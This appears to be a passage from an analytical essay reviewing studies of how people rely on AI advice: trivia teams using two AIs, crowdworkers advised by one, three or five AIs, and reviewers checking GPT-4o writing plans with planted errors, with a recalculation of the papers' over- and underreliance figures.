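Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing between their two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time, and always knowing which AI to pick would have given it 77.6% of the time. The teams therefore did better with the AIs than either could alone.

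The choice of questions helped make this possible. The organisers asked for questions on which the strengths of people and AIs would offset each other's weaknesses. The AIs did much better than people on 45% of the questions and much worse on 11%. The teams would have had less to gain on questions that people and AIs found equally hard for the same reasons.

### Three conclusions from one set of decisions

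The paper reports that underreliance (3.9%) was more common than overreliance (1.7%), and recommends designing systems to reduce underreliance. Its detailed breakdown also supports two other conclusions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Which decisions count | Kept a wrong answer although an AI was right | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 of 998 (3.9%) | 11 of 666 (1.7%) |
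| Neither AI gave the team's answer | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |
| Neither AI gave the team's answer, and the team was confident | 13 of 157 (8.3%) | 5 of 56 (8.9%) |

In the first row, underreliance is about twice as common as overreliance. In the second, overreliance is about six times as common as underreliance, and in the third the two are almost equally common.

Overreliance looks rare in the first row because at least one AI agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right, so these teams had little reason to change their minds. Underreliance looks rare in the first two rows because, in most cases where the team was wrong, it had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it gave, so it had little reason to resist the AI's advice.

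The third row is the fairest comparison, since the teams had an answer they believed in and no support from either AI. It suggests that neither error was more common, although five and 13 mistakes are too few to be sure. (The totals in the first row also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, so all of these figures are approximate.)

The third row also suggests that the teams were very good at telling when to switch. They abandoned about 92% of their wrong answers and 9% of their right ones, a difference of 83 percentage points. The difference was 1.5 points for people in the hotel-review experiment who saw advice without explanations.

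Expertise is one possible reason. Another is that people often recognise the answer to a trivia question once someone names it, which they can't do with a fake hotel review. The teams could also talk to one another and compare two AIs. The study had no group of novices playing the same games, so it can't separate these explanations.

### When one AI agrees with a mistake

The study's error rate was highest when the team was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI was right, a situation that RAIR and RSR weren't designed for. The teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases (64.5%), which *AI, Take the Wheel* attributes to confirmation bias.

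That may be unfair to the teams. The same breakdown implies at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other AI gave a wrong answer. So when one AI agreed with the team, the other disagreed, and one of the two answers was correct, the team was right about six times out of seven, and keeping its answer was usually the best choice.

The teams also did more than count votes. They switched answers in 11 of the 31 cases where they were wrong, but in at most 3 of the 183 or more cases where they were right.

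The study's evidence on explanations is weaker because the researchers didn't assign them at random. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, but AIs that cite clues may also be more convincing in other ways. The researchers also tested 57 features of the explanations one at a time. The presence of quotation marks best predicted which AI a team would choose, while GPT-4o's rating of how well the AI had understood the question best predicted whether the AI was right. Citing specific evidence was the only feature among the top predictors of both.

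Teams also seemed to learn. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions, better AIs or stronger players, because the rounds had different themes, teams could choose their AIs again between rounds, and only the more successful teams reached the playoffs.

### Advice from three or five AIs

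*More Isn't Always Better* varied the number of AIs directly. It recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned over 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a date again.

Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right in 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the tree's main reasons into a written explanation. In the first study, 260 people answered each case, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right about 64% of the time.

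Final accuracy on the income task was higher with three AIs than with one (73.7% vs. 70.6%, p = 0.012), as was median accuracy on the dating task (68% vs. 64%, p = 0.002). The difference on the reoffending task was not significant, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

But the number of AIs had no significant effect on RAIR or RSR, which were scored by whether people followed the majority of the AIs. It changed only one reliance measure, the agreement rate for reoffending, which rose from 80% with one AI to 85% with five. Judged by accuracy, three AIs helped, even though RAIR and RSR showed no significant difference in how people used the advice.

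Both could be right, because a majority vote tends to be more accurate than a single vote. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. These AIs had learned from the same data, so their mistakes probably overlapped, which would make the gain smaller. But more accurate advice can raise people's accuracy even when RAIR and RSR stay the same. The first person in the running example went from 69 to 79 correct answers this way after getting a better AI.

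People in this experiment were not good at telling right advice from wrong. Across the nine combinations of task and number of AIs, RAIR + RSR − 1 was between −0.02 and 0.20.

### When all the AIs agree

Whether the AIs agreed with one another mattered more than how many there were. These are the scores for people who saw three AIs:

| Task and advice | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
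| Income, all three agree | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Income, two against one | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Reoffending, all three agree | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Reoffending, two against one | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Dating, all three agree | 0.59 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Dating, two against one | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

In every task, people followed unanimous advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. All six differences in RAIR and RSR are significant. The last column changes little, so unanimity seems to have made people agree with the AIs more overall without helping them recognise the AIs' mistakes.

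*More Isn't Always Better* concludes that a high level of consensus fosters overreliance. The drop in RSR supports this, but when all three AIs agreed, seeing their advice made people significantly more accurate about reoffending and dating. Unanimous advice is more likely to be right, so it makes sense to follow it more often, but people who do will also follow it more often when it is wrong.

For income, unanimous advice produced no such gain. People ended up right in 57% of the cases where they had first disagreed with all three AIs. Together with their RAIR and RSR, this implies that the AIs were right in only about half of those disagreements, compared with probably most of those about dating. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over people who sometimes had few usable cases. Yet people switched to the AIs' answer more often for income (84% of disagreements)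 than for dating (63%), even though switching helped them less for income.

The cases where the AIs agreed may also differ from the others in how hard they are for people, because agreement was not assigned experimentally. A fairer test would show the same case with unanimous advice to some people and divided advice to others.

The paper also recommends showing minority views, because a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. This finding needs the same caution. In the reoffending task with five AIs, people used correct advice less when one AI dissented than when all five agreed (RAIR was 0.35 and 0.68, respectively). Their resistance to wrong advice didn't differ significantly (RSR was 0.50 and 0.58).

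It isn't clear that social pressure caused any of this. The researchers asked people whether the AI felt pushy and whether it seemed more intelligent than they were, then compared the answers with their switch rates. Only three of the 18 correlations across tasks and numbers of AIs were significant. People may instead have treated agreement among the AIs as evidence.

In a second study, another 88 people saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. These participants' accuracy, agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen three ordinary AIs. But each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in RAIR.

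### Questions about an AI's plan

Many language model tools now write a plan before they produce a document, so people have more to check than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice its mistakes.

In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed a plan and draft by GPT-4o for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it over into the drafts. One plan contained an incorrect step, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

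Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered any questions assigned to their group, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Ghosh and colleagues counted overreliance when someone's feedback missed a planted error, and underreliance when someone rejected work that had no planted error. Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. Underreliance didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

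So the experiment supports choosing the assumptions exercise over the what-if exercise, but it doesn't clearly show that either is better than asking no questions. Even the first conclusion is less secure than the p-value suggests. The published effect sizes imply that the test treated each person's judgements of the three flawed plans as independent. The groups were also unequal, with 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the group with no questions, even though people were assigned to the groups in turn. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to people dropping out. If people who found the assumptions exercise tedious were more likely to leave, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

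Ghosh and colleagues also analyzed the same answers with a mixed-effects model of whether each person's feedback was accurate, allowing for differences between people and tasks. In this model, the assumptions group had significantly lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), even though its raw accuracy was the highest of any group.

The model also gives higher odds of accuracy for tasks where the plan contained an error, even though people's raw accuracy was lower on those tasks. The researchers may have accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, which would explain the reversal. If so, the result would be good evidence that the assumptions exercise works. Otherwise, it contradicts the paper's main conclusion.

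The assumptions group changed its readiness ratings significantly more often than the group with no questions (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant in a mixed-effects model. This measure counts changes in either direction, so becoming more satisfied with a flawed plan would count the same as noticing the flaw.

Scoring is also harder here than for a hotel review, because a draft can have faults that nobody planted. A person who found a real weakness in a supposedly error-free essay and rejected the essay would count as under-relying on the AI. All participants knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, so they had a reason to look for such weaknesses.

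Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, although the what-if group missed the most planted errors.
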